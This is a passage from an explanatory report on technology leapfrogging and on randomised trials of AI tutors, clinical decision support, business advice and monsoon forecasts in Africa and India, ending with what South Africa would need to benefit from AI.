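After allowing for differences in income, Comin and Mestieri found that countries outside the West used technologies about half as intensively as Western countries on average, and that the gap was wider for recent inventions than for old ones. Even the internet and mobile phones fit this pattern in their estimates, although their analysis of incomes ends in 2000, before most Africans had a mobile phone.

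They then put these trends into a model of economic growth. In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. In the model, differences in how technology spread accounted for about 75% of that increase. Late arrival mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, and the growing gap in use accounted for the divergence in the twentieth. This is a simulation, so the exact share depends on the model, but they still found a widening gap in use when they changed several of its assumptions. They did not try to explain what caused the gap. Possible causes include missing complementary inputs, taxes, poor access to credit and resistance from established businesses.

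World Bank researchers looked at technologies that had reached at least 5% of their potential users, according to NextBillion's *The Limits of Leapfrogging*. In rich countries, 23 of 28 went on to pass 50%. In developing countries, only 6 of 67 did, although some of the others may have needed more time. A small group in the capital can adopt a technology early without much effect on the rest of the country.

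### Mobile phones and mobile money

The mobile phone did reach the rest of Kenya. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) describes it as one of the most quickly and widely adopted technologies in human history. By the time of the study, 96% of households had a mobile phone.

Mobile phones could spread with unusually little else in place. A company could cover a whole village from one mast instead of running a cable to every house. Customers could pay in advance in small amounts, so the company did not need to check their credit or send them bills. People without electricity at home could charge a phone at a shop, and anyone who could talk could use one. Companies still needed cables between cities and power for the masts, but they could provide both themselves and recover the cost from customers.

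Comparing mobile phones only with landlines can easily exaggerate this success. A country with 20 mobile phones and one landline per thousand people has 20 times as many mobiles as landlines, but hardly anyone there can make a call. *Relative and absolute components of leapfrogging in mobile phones by developing countries* (James, 2014) therefore argues that a measure of leapfrogging should also include absolute numbers. African countries also leapfrogged mainly as users, buying most of their handsets and network equipment from companies outside Africa.

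Kenya then built a new service, M-PESA, on its phone networks. Launched in March 2007, it lets people keep money on a phone and send it by text message. Customers hand cash to a local agent, who adds it to their account, and they can withdraw it from an agent elsewhere. Many Kenyans could therefore do without a bank branch, but M-PESA needed many agents instead. Suri and Jack counted 110,000 of them in a country with 2,700 cash machines.

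To find out whether mobile money made people richer, Suri and Jack compared households that had gained several agents within a kilometre of their home between 2008 and 2010 with households that had gained none. They could not just compare users with non-users, because people who sign up for mobile money may already be doing better. They had found that the locations of new agents in those years had little to do with how well nearby households were already doing, so they could attribute much of the difference between the two groups in 2014 to mobile money.

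The effects were largest in households headed by women. Those that had gained six agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than similar households that had gained none. Their rate of extreme poverty, meaning consumption below $1.25 a day, was 9.2 percentage points lower. Applying their results to the whole country, Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

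The 194,000 figure became famous, but it is less certain than the spread of the service. Suri and Jack began with 3,000 households in 2008 but had data on only 1,608 in 2014, because they dropped Nairobi from the survey and lost 35% of the sample elsewhere. When they measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, they found no clear effect overall. Households headed by women still gained, but by less than half as much as in the first comparison.

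Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *The curious case of M-Pesa's miraculous poverty reduction powers*, challenged the findings and complained that development agencies had accepted them uncritically. They compared the enthusiasm for digital finance with that for microcredit (very small loans to poor people) in earlier years. ROAPE's *Another False Messiah* pointed out that Suri and Jack's research was funded by the Gates Foundation and Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, an organisation that promotes access to finance. This funding is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

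The study's design raises a more serious doubt, because Suri and Jack compared households within the same local area. If a woman near an agent opened a food stall and took customers from a stall further away, they could have counted her gain but not the other stallholder's loss. The national total could then be too high even if every household answered the survey accurately.

There is better evidence that mobile money helps people cope with setbacks. In earlier work, Suri and Jack found that people with access to it received help faster, and from more people, after an illness or a loss of income. Kenyans gained this benefit without waiting for banks to open thousands of branches, though it falls far short of catching up with a rich country.

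### Computers without teaching

Peru is a clear example of failure. Its government gave small, cheap laptops to children in rural primary schools as part of One Laptop per Child, an international project whose founders hoped that children would learn largely by exploring. Cristia, Ibarrarán, Cueto and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied about 320 schools, some of them chosen at random to receive the laptops. In the chosen schools, the number of computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, but after 15 months the researchers found no improvement in mathematics or language.

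The computers arrived, the children used them, and there were some gains on tests of general reasoning. But teachers had little guidance on how to use the laptops in particular lessons, and most of the schools had no internet connection. The laptops didn't let the schools leapfrog, because they depended on good teaching, which was already in short supply.

South Africa had a related plan in the 1990s. Steinmueller described a project that aimed to provide solar power for ICTs in all 16,400 of the country's remote schools by 2000. He presented it as a way of leapfrogging the national grid, but gave no results. Even where solar panels make up for a missing power line, teachers still need to learn how to use computers in their lessons.

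### Building AI and using it

The conditions for leapfrogging look poor for a country that wants to build frontier models. Brezis and colleagues' argument works only if the leaders reject the new technology at first. With AI, the leaders were among the first adopters. Large American technology companies already had engineers, data centres and customers that were useful for AI, so their experience helped them instead of holding them back. Low wages are also less of an advantage, because chips and electricity make up much of the cost of training a frontier model, and neither is necessarily cheaper in a poor country.

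The model also assumes that the leader's progress slows as its technology matures. That might not happen if AI helps researchers build better AI. The leader would then learn faster as it moved ahead, and a follower could fall further behind even while improving every year.

The window of opportunity that Pérez described was wider in the early 2010s, when a university group could train one of the world's best image-recognition models on a couple of graphics cards. Much of the science is still public, but the largest training runs are now extremely expensive, and only a few companies have experience of them. China shows that a country can still come close to the leaders in AI. It already had a great many engineers, a huge home market and large internet companies of its own, which is the kind of preparation Pérez had in mind. Most of the other BRICS members are much less prepared.

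A new method that needed far fewer chips could give poorer countries another chance, though the leaders could adopt it too. Betting on such a change is also risky. An interview in Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, calls leapfrogging a "double-edged sword" and gives the example of Solyndra, an American solar company that went bankrupt.

The prospects for using AI are better. A clinic with no computer systems can choose its software freely, while a hospital in a rich country may have to connect an AI tool to several old systems and renegotiate contracts with their suppliers. Even an imperfect tool could also be an improvement for a rural patient who would otherwise see no specialist, but only trials can establish whether its mistakes would do more harm than having no advice.

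But new technologies depend on some of the old systems that poorer countries lack. An AI tool that checks for dangerous combinations of medicines needs a record of what the patient is taking. If the clinic keeps its records on paper, or not at all, somebody has to create digital ones first. The tool is also of little use if it recommends a medicine that the clinic can't get.

Low wages can discourage the use of AI, whereas in Brezis and colleagues' model they encourage the use of new technology. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI service costs $200 a month and does half of a clerk's work. An employer who pays a clerk $3,000 a month would save $1,500 by using it, but one who pays $300 would save only $150, less than the service costs. AI therefore has more to offer poorer countries when it provides services people lack, such as specialist advice or individual tutoring, than when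 it replaces low-paid workers. Using AI this way would also cause fewer of the job losses that Ramaphosa worries about.

People need less technical skill to start using AI than they did for earlier computer systems, because they can give it instructions in ordinary language. They still need to know enough to notice when an answer is wrong. Many chatbots are available in dozens of countries as soon as they are released, so the delay in arrival that Comin and Mestieri measured in years can shrink to days for anyone with a phone and a connection. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, incomes will then depend more on how intensively people use it than on when it arrives. In that case, a few months of safety testing before a release would matter less to a poorer country than a lasting shortage of electricity, records or trained staff, although a delay of many years could still do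 harm.

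## What have trials of AI in developing countries found?

According to the World Bank's announcement *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly close their gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. The evidence behind such hopes is thin in places. The *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which the announcement was promoting, found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

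The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI tool. The people who get it and those who don't should be alike at the start, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tool and whatever came with it. Most trials so far used models from 2023 or 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

### Chatbots as tutors

Three trials in West Africa gave pupils a chatbot to study with. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested after-school English tutoring in Nigeria, and *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested a mathematics tutor called Rori in Ghana. The most recent, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the educational technology organisation Fab AI, measured the effect of using Google's chatbot in ordinary mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone.

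| | Nigeria | Ghana | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | De Simone and colleagues | Henkel and colleagues | Google and Fab AI |
| Dates | June to July 2024 | February to August 2023 | October to December 2025 |
| Pupils | 1,328 entered the lottery; 759 took the final test | 637 at the start; about a quarter dropped out | 1,763 in 48 classes |
| AI tool | Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4 | Rori, through WhatsApp | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro |
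| Use | Twelve 90-minute sessions after school | One hour a week in a study period | Half of mathematics lessons for eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Usual classes, no extra sessions | Usual classes, no Rori | Usual mathematics lessons |
| Gain, in standard deviations | 0.24 in English | 0.36 in mathematics | 0.26 in mathematics |
| Interests | World Bank staff wrote the paper; the Mastercard Foundation gave money | One author worked for Rising Academies, which makes Rori | Google staff co-wrote the report; Google.org and the Gates Foundation gave money |

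The dates and dropout rate for Ghana come from *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

Education researchers report gains in standard deviations because every test has its own scale. The standard deviation describes how widely scores are spread. On most tests, about two thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. The size of an effect is then:

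effect = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

If pupils average 50 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would be 2.6 marks. That would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about ten others. It is also a large gain for this kind of research. De Simone and colleagues cite a review of randomised trials in the schools of poorer countries that found a median effect on test scores of 0.10 standard deviations.

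Both of the more recent trials also converted their gains into years of schooling, which makes them sound much more impressive. De Simone and colleagues equated six weeks of tutoring with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and Google and Fab AI put their gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years. These conversions divide the gain by what pupils normally learn in a year, which the figures for Sierra Leone imply is only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. The results therefore reflect how little pupils usually learn as much as the chatbot's effect, and they do not mean that pupils covered two years of the curriculum in two months.

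The trial in Nigeria could not separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of extra study. Pupils at nine state schools in Benin City volunteered for the programme, and a lottery decided who could attend up to 18 hours of additional English. Those chosen worked in pairs while a teacher, who had taken a three-day course, gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task. The other volunteers got no extra English, so a teacher with a textbook might have produced part of the same gain.

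Among pupils who had won a place, 36% missed the final test, as did 50% of those who had not won one. If the winners who stayed away were mostly weak pupils, the result would overstate the gain. De Simone and colleagues recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils and still found a gain. But when they left out one large school, which supplied a third of the sample, the gain on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16. More reassuringly, the tutored pupils also did better, by 0.21, on the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

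They also predicted gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of tutoring. This assumes that every session adds as much as the one before, and six weeks of data are weak evidence for that.

The Sierra Leone trial has the best design of the three. Its AI sessions replaced half of the normal lessons, so the pupils didn't spend more time on mathematics than the comparison group. All the teachers received the same training before the lottery assigned their classes. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. These precautions matter because Google was testing its own product. The result is still imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49.

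The Sierra Leone trial used Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much stronger model than the GPT-4 used in Nigeria, yet the gains were about the same size. The trials differed in subject, length and the age of the pupils, so this is only weak evidence that stronger models add little. But explaining fractions to a 13-year-old doesn't require a frontier model, and better models may not help much if pupils struggle to read or type.

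How the chatbot teaches probably matters more. In Sierra Leone, pupils used a mode called Guided Learning, in which 76% of the chatbot's messages included a guiding question and only 2% gave a direct solution. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Turkey where pupils who relied too heavily on a chatbot did better at first but could end up learning less, while a version instructed to act as a tutor had more positive effects.

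The results also help explain why laptops alone did not raise test scores in Peru. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, wrote the opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and discussed the answers with the whole class. Each school also had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. A government that bought only the tablets would have a programme closer to Peru's.

### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

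In Kenya, many patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma, instead of a doctor. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check these officers' work. While an officer types notes into a patient's electronic record, a model from OpenAI reads them in the background. The officer sees a green light if the model finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The officer can ignore the advice.

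Penda had already tried software with fixed rules, which could not cope with the variety of cases, and then an earlier AI version in February 2024. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff then redesigned the tool to step in at important decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

In July 2025, Penda and OpenAI published results from nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Doctors identified the errors by reviewing written records, so a tool that helps clinicians write fuller notes can make their care look better than it was. Penda ran the clinics and OpenAI supplied the model, so both had an interest in a good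 result.

A randomised trial has since tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to have AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 participating patients. Researchers telephoned the patients after three and fourteen days, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors decided whether the treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

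Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. After allowing for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The true effect is probably between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helped patients, but it did not rule out a modest benefit.

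The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, which would be remarkable for any tool in clinics where 98% of treatments already succeed. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in officers' notes from the AI group. But the tool made no clear difference to how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition in children.

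Patients may have missed some of the potential benefit because officers often did not fully follow the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red light and judged 92% of its advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed that advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in just 28% of cases. A better model alone would not fix this, because most of the advice was already good. But 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so requiring officers to always follow it would have harmed some patients.

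Individual patients can benefit even when average outcomes barely change. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report about Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, who heard a whoosh through a stethoscope while examining a baby. She says she would normally have sent the child home, but the tool helped her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Such cases are rare among thousands of coughs and fevers, and a two-week study of treatment failure could easily miss the benefit to these patients.

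Running the model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures leave out the computers, electronic records and maintenance staff, which Penda already had. Penda also regularly audited its clinicians. A rural public clinic might gain more from AI because its care has more room for improvement, or it might gain nothing because it has no digital records for the model to read.

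Commercial interests were weaker in this trial than in the 2025 study. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing the trial or analysing the data. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better. They also report that Kenya's medical device regulator decided AI Consult was not within its remit, which bears on Ramaphosa's call for outside checks. Researchers funded by a charitable grant carried out the most careful check on the tool.

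### Reading X-rays for tuberculosis

South Africa has one of the world's heaviest burdens of tuberculosis, so AI that reads chest X-rays is an obvious candidate for its clinics. The software scores each image for how likely the disease is, and staff send everyone above a chosen score for a laboratory test. A lower cut-off catches more cases but also means paying to test more healthy people. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has recommended such software for screening people aged 15 and over.

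AI is attractive for tuberculosis screening because a clinic could use it to screen people without a radiologist. The World Bank says the global shortage of radiologists is worst in poorer countries, and its report describes tuberculosis screening as a trade-off between cost-effectiveness and the ability to scale up. A clinic would still need an X-ray machine, a laboratory and medicines.

Accuracy is the easiest thing to measure, because researchers can compare the software's scores with laboratory results. But an accurate score helps a patient only if somebody follows it up with a test and treatment. X-rays can also be harder to interpret in South Africa, because tuberculosis often looks different in people with HIV, of whom the country has millions, and scars from an earlier infection can resemble active disease. A cut-off score that works well in another country may therefore send too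 many or too few South Africans for testing, so health officials would have to check it on local patients first.

### Business advice that hurt weaker firms

Teachers were involved in the tutoring trials, but in a trial in Kenya, small business owners had to judge an AI adviser's suggestions by themselves. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues gave businesses the adviser and tracked their revenues and profits.

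The researchers recruited 640 owners of businesses such as food stalls, farms and car washes, and ran the trial from May to November 2023. Half of the owners, chosen by lottery, could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help through WhatsApp. Eighty per cent had never used a tool like ChatGPT, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article the researchers wrote for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The researchers are business school academics and were not testing their own product.

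On average, the adviser made no detectable difference, but its effect differed between businesses that had been doing well before the trial and those that had not. The working-paper version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, put the gap between the two effects at 0.27 standard deviations. The stronger businesses did about 15% better with the adviser than similar ones without it, while the weaker businesses did about 8% worse.

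If the groups were equal in size, these effects would average to a gain of 3.5%. Small businesses' takings vary so much from month to month that a trial of 640 owners is too small to distinguish that gain from zero. A government that looked only at the average might conclude that the adviser was harmless, when it may have reduced the poorest owners' income. The subgroup results are based on fewer businesses, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the groups differed.

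The researchers first suspected that owners of weaker businesses asked about harder problems, which GPT-4 handled badly. Those owners may also have found it harder to tell good suggestions from bad ones, or lacked the money to carry out the good ones properly. For example, if the adviser suggests cutting prices to attract customers, an owner with spare stock and a healthy margin might profit, while one who barely covers costs could lose money on every sale.

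GPT-4 was released in 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer outright mistakes and ask more about the business before answering. Its advice would still depend on what the owner told it. More recent evidence shows a similar pattern, though it covers who uses AI, not whether they profit. The World Bank reports that firms that were already more productive and innovative are more likely to adopt AI and to use it in sophisticated ways, and that the gap between small and large firms is widest for more complex uses.

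### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

The largest of these programmes was run by the Indian government, which in 2025 sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states text messages forecasting when the monsoon would arrive. The forecasts came from AI weather models combined with a statistical model of past monsoons.

The monsoon's arrival date matters because farmers have to decide what to plant, how much land to use and how much to spend on seed and fertiliser before they know when the rain will come. In a summary of one forecasting study, J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, says a monsoon that arrives three weeks late reduces rice yields by roughly 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%. Farmers' guesses about the date can differ by up to four weeks.

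The 2025 forecasts correctly predicted an unusual dry spell early in the season. It is harder to establish whether they made farmers better off, and the number of people who received them does not show this. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India, Kharif 2025* describes an evaluation by the non-profit organisation that helped to deliver the messages. The evaluation covers whether farmers understood them, changed what or when they planted, spent less and lost fewer crops.

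After a 2024 pilot that reached 9.45 million people, 90% of surveyed farmers said the forecasts were useful for planting decisions, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. This is weak evidence that harvests improved, because a farmer loses nothing by telling a surveyor that a free service was useful.

The best evidence on farmers' behaviour comes from an earlier and much smaller experiment. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that Fiona Burlig, Amir Jina and colleagues gave a local forecast to farmers in about 250 villages, and that farmers changed their decisions when accurate information reached them early enough. IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026) cites World Bank figures from the state of Telangana, where Burlig's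 team worked, showing that some farmers raised their spending by as much as a third and others had net savings of up to $560.

These two results are consistent, because a useful forecast can lead neighbours with different expectations to make opposite choices. A farmer who expects a good season should invest more, and one who expects a bad season should spend less on the farm and perhaps look for other work. The phrase "up to" describes the largest effects, not what a typical farmer gained.

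*India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, an article on the science news site SciDev.Net, reports a claim that such forecasts generate more than $100 for farmers for every dollar the government invests. This is more plausible than it sounds, because text messages cost almost nothing to send. If each message cost two cents, farmers would need to gain only $2 each on average. But the estimate extrapolates from small studies to tens of millions of people who received a short message and no explanation.

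Mistakes also do more harm at this scale. If a wrong forecast leads farmers to sow too early, the seedlings may die in a dry spell and the farmers have to buy seed again. In the same article, the plant scientist Arun Shanker of India's Central Research Institute for Dryland Agriculture argued that messages about rain should also cover soil moisture, heat and the crop's growth stage.

On 10 September 2026, three days before Ramaphosa spoke in New Delhi, the OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring AI forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer. The recipients include the University of Chicago and Precision Development, which are also measuring the benefits of the forecasts they are being funded to expand. Both have good records as researchers, but a separate evaluation would be useful.

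### Trained staff and unequal gains

Results were generally best where people were trained and supervised. Teachers supervised the sessions in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, whereas the Kenyan business owners had only their own judgement to rely on. This comparison is at most suggestive, because none of the trials assigned supervision at random. Ghana may provide a better test. Rori's first trial took place in Rising Academies' own schools, and J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a planned study of how well it works in 24 other private and government schools, and especially whether staff use it as intended. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a larger trial to follow, in a wider range of schools.

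Supervision does not guarantee a benefit either. Penda had trained clinicians, regular audits and a carefully designed tool, yet patients' outcomes barely changed. Penda may already have been too well run for the tool to make a large difference. If so, AI helps most in places that are organised enough to use it but still have plenty of room to improve, and the poorest clinics and schools may not be organised enough.

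People who were already ahead often gained more. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 standard deviations for every standard deviation higher a pupil started. If that relationship holds across the range, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started one below gained about 0.06. Google and Fab AI suspect that poor reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held the weaker pupils back.

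In Nigeria, pupils from richer families and those with better marks also gained more, although poorer and weaker pupils still made progress. Girls there gained more than boys, which partly closed a gap, but an unusual girls' school may have influenced that result. The Kenyan result is the most worrying, because the weaker businesses seem to have lost money. A country's averages could rise in all these areas while the gap between its richer and poorer citizens grew.

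The samples also left out many of the poorest people. The Nigerian researchers chose schools that had computer labs, and Penda's patients attended private clinics in a capital city. These trials are therefore weak evidence of how AI would work in a village school in the Eastern Cape.

### Would these gains let a country skip a stage?

In these cases AI made existing services somewhat better, or may have, but it didn't replace them in the way that M-PESA let many Kenyans do without a bank branch. Pupils in the tutoring trials still needed a school and a teacher, and clinics using AI Consult still needed a clinical officer to examine the patient. Such improvements can be well worth paying for, but a country would have to go on training teachers and clinicians.

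The trials were also short. Pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone took their tests soon after using the chatbot for a couple of months, while it was still a novelty, and gains from school programmes often shrink once the programme ends. To change a country's prospects, the gains would have to last, add up over years of schooling and lead to better work. Expansion would also be hard to staff, because the Sierra Leone trial needed one monitor for each of its twelve schools, and a programme covering 10,000 schools on the same terms would need 10,000 monitors.

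Weather forecasting comes closest to leapfrogging. Traditional forecasts depend on expensive supercomputers, and the OpenAI Foundation notes that AI systems can do as well or better with far less computing power, so a poorer country could offer good local forecasts without first building a large forecasting centre. It can deliver them through phones that most farmers already have, without a teacher or nurse present. But AI forecasts depend on satellites, weather stations and decades of past observations. A farmer who learns that the rains will be late also needs money for different seed or somewhere else to find work.

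## What would South Africa need, and could AI leave it further behind?

South Africa is better prepared for AI than most African countries, but much less prepared than the countries that build the strongest models. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores countries' preparedness for AI from 0 to 1, with up to 0.25 for each of four components. The scores below are a selection from *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025). Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

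| Country | Digital infrastructure | Innovation and economic integration | Skills and labour policy | Regulation and ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| South Africa | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Brazil | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| India | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
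| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Nigeria | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.34 |

South Africa is level with Brazil and India on this measure, and its widest gap with China is in digital infrastructure. But the index adds the components together, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. In practice, complementary inputs often can't substitute for each other. For example, fast internet can't make up for a clinic's missing digital records.

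### Electricity

A few years ago, South Africa's most obvious need would have been electricity. Eskom, the state power company, could not generate enough, so it cut power to one district after another for hours at a time, a practice known as load shedding. By 30 November 2026, Eskom had gone more than 560 days without load shedding, according to SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026). Its power stations could deliver 68% of their maximum output, the highest share in six years, and the company said it had about 6,600 megawatts to spare.

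The surplus partly reflects weak demand, since some factories have closed and many better-off households have bought solar panels. It also doesn't help a school whose local equipment is overloaded. Eskom still cuts supply to some areas where illegal connections could damage the network. These cuts affected 102,551 customers in November, down from about 1.69 million, and Eskom aims to end them by 2027, according to SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026). Many households also struggle to pay for power, and only 27% of the 2.1 million customers who qualify for a free monthly allowance have registered for it.

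South Africa's remaining electricity problems are therefore mostly local. Elsewhere on the continent, the problems are far more basic. Roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home.

### Internet access and the price of data

About four in five South Africans use the internet, compared with fewer than two in five people across Africa. Most South African users rely on mobile phones, and mobile data has long been expensive. In 2019 South Africa's Competition Commission found that prices were too high and that poor customers, who buy data in small amounts, paid more per megabyte than richer ones. Operators have since cut their prices.

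The price of data matters less for text chatbots than for most other online services. If a question and its answer use 50 kilobytes, a gigabyte covers 20,000 such exchanges. Speech and photographs use far more data, so the price matters more for people who read poorly, who have the most to gain from speaking to a chatbot, and for nurses, who may need to send a picture of a rash.

Microsoft estimates that 23.1% of working-age South Africans were using generative AI in early 2026, up from 21.1% in late 2025. This was the highest share in Africa, followed by Namibia and Botswana at about 15%. According to TechCentral, Microsoft models these figures from activity on its own products, adjusting for its market share and for internet access.

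Other methods can give very different figures. In Kenya, one survey found that 97.5% of online adults had used an AI tool in the past month, while another report put the country's usage at 8.7% (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*). The survey left out everyone who was offline and counted people who had used AI only once. South Africa's 23.1% is therefore more useful for comparing countries within Microsoft's data than as a count of users, and it doesn't measure how much people do with AI.

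### Chips and data centres

The best-known attempt to bring AI computing power to South Africa comes from Cassava Technologies, a pan-African company founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa. TechCentral reported that Cassava planned to install 3,000 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) in South Africa by June 2025. The company might spend up to $720 million in total on facilities there and in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco.

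The project has grown but is late. Masiyiwa announced in November 2025 that Cassava had acquired 12,000 GPUs (Mzekandaba, 2025, *Cassava's Cape-based AI factory makes headway*). ITWeb reported that in May 2026 the Cape Town site was still preparing to go live and the company was planning a second one in Johannesburg.

Power is unlikely to be the main obstacle for projects of this size. If each GPU needs two kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 12,000 of them would draw 24 megawatts, or about 0.4% of Eskom's surplus. South Africa also has an established data-centre industry. Daily Maverick's *The wheeling and dealing behind South Africa's AI factories* (2026) describes a building boom in data centres that use as much power as small cities. But a data centre can hold bank records or run websites without chips suited to AI, so the boom doesn't show how much AI computing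 South Africans can use.

In March 2025 Microsoft promised to spend 5.4 billion rand, then about $300 million, on cloud and AI infrastructure in South Africa by the end of 2027. Local data centres can shorten delays and let a hospital keep its data in the country, but Microsoft still decides what to charge and which models to offer.

Cassava is an African company, but its chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government controls their export. In early 2025, Cerutti and colleagues noted an American plan to restrict sales of advanced chips country by country. The government dropped it a few months later, but a country that spends heavily on Nvidia's hardware has to consider that a future administration might revive the plan.

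### Skilled people and working public services

South Africa has good universities, large banks and experienced software engineers, but too few for everything it wants to do. Foreign employers can also hire a skilled engineer in Cape Town remotely, so a government department has to compete with salaries in dollars or pounds.

The shortage of basic skills affects many more people. In an international test in 2021, 81% of South African pupils in their fourth year of school could not read well enough to understand a simple text. Poor reading may also have held back the weaker pupils in the Sierra Leone trial. A chatbot that teaches mainly through writing may therefore be least useful in the schools with the greatest need.

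Large employers have adopted AI quickly without always knowing what they gain from it. Van Rooyen reported in *SA firms are all-in on AI, but most can't prove it pays* (2026) that 93% of the organisations in an index of large South African organisations used generative AI, but only 27% could measure its value. The others may still have benefited, but they would struggle to tell a useful tool from a waste of money.

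The same problem is harder for public services, because their users can't go elsewhere. Many public clinics still keep paper files, which a tool like Penda's can't read. Automation can also exclude people. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the government had unlawfully excluded poor people from a monthly grant for the unemployed, partly by accepting only online applications and relying on automated checks of databases and bank accounts. The government appealed. Officials couldn't make those checks work fairly for everyone, even though they were much simpler than a language model.

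### Why models do worse in isiZulu than in English

About a quarter of South African households speak isiZulu, and fewer than a tenth speak English. But the internet has vastly more text in English than in isiZulu, and language models learn mostly from text that developers collect there.

The shortage of text matters even before a model is trained, because software first splits the text into pieces called tokens, which it chooses largely by how often strings of letters occur in the training data. A common English word usually gets its own token. The isiZulu word *ngiyakuthanda*, "I love you", combines *ngi* (I), *ya* (a present-tense marker), *ku* (you) and *thanda* (love). Software with little isiZulu to learn from may cut the word into many pieces that don't match these parts. AI companies usually charge by the token, so an isiZulu question that takes twice as many tokens as the same question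 in English costs twice as much.

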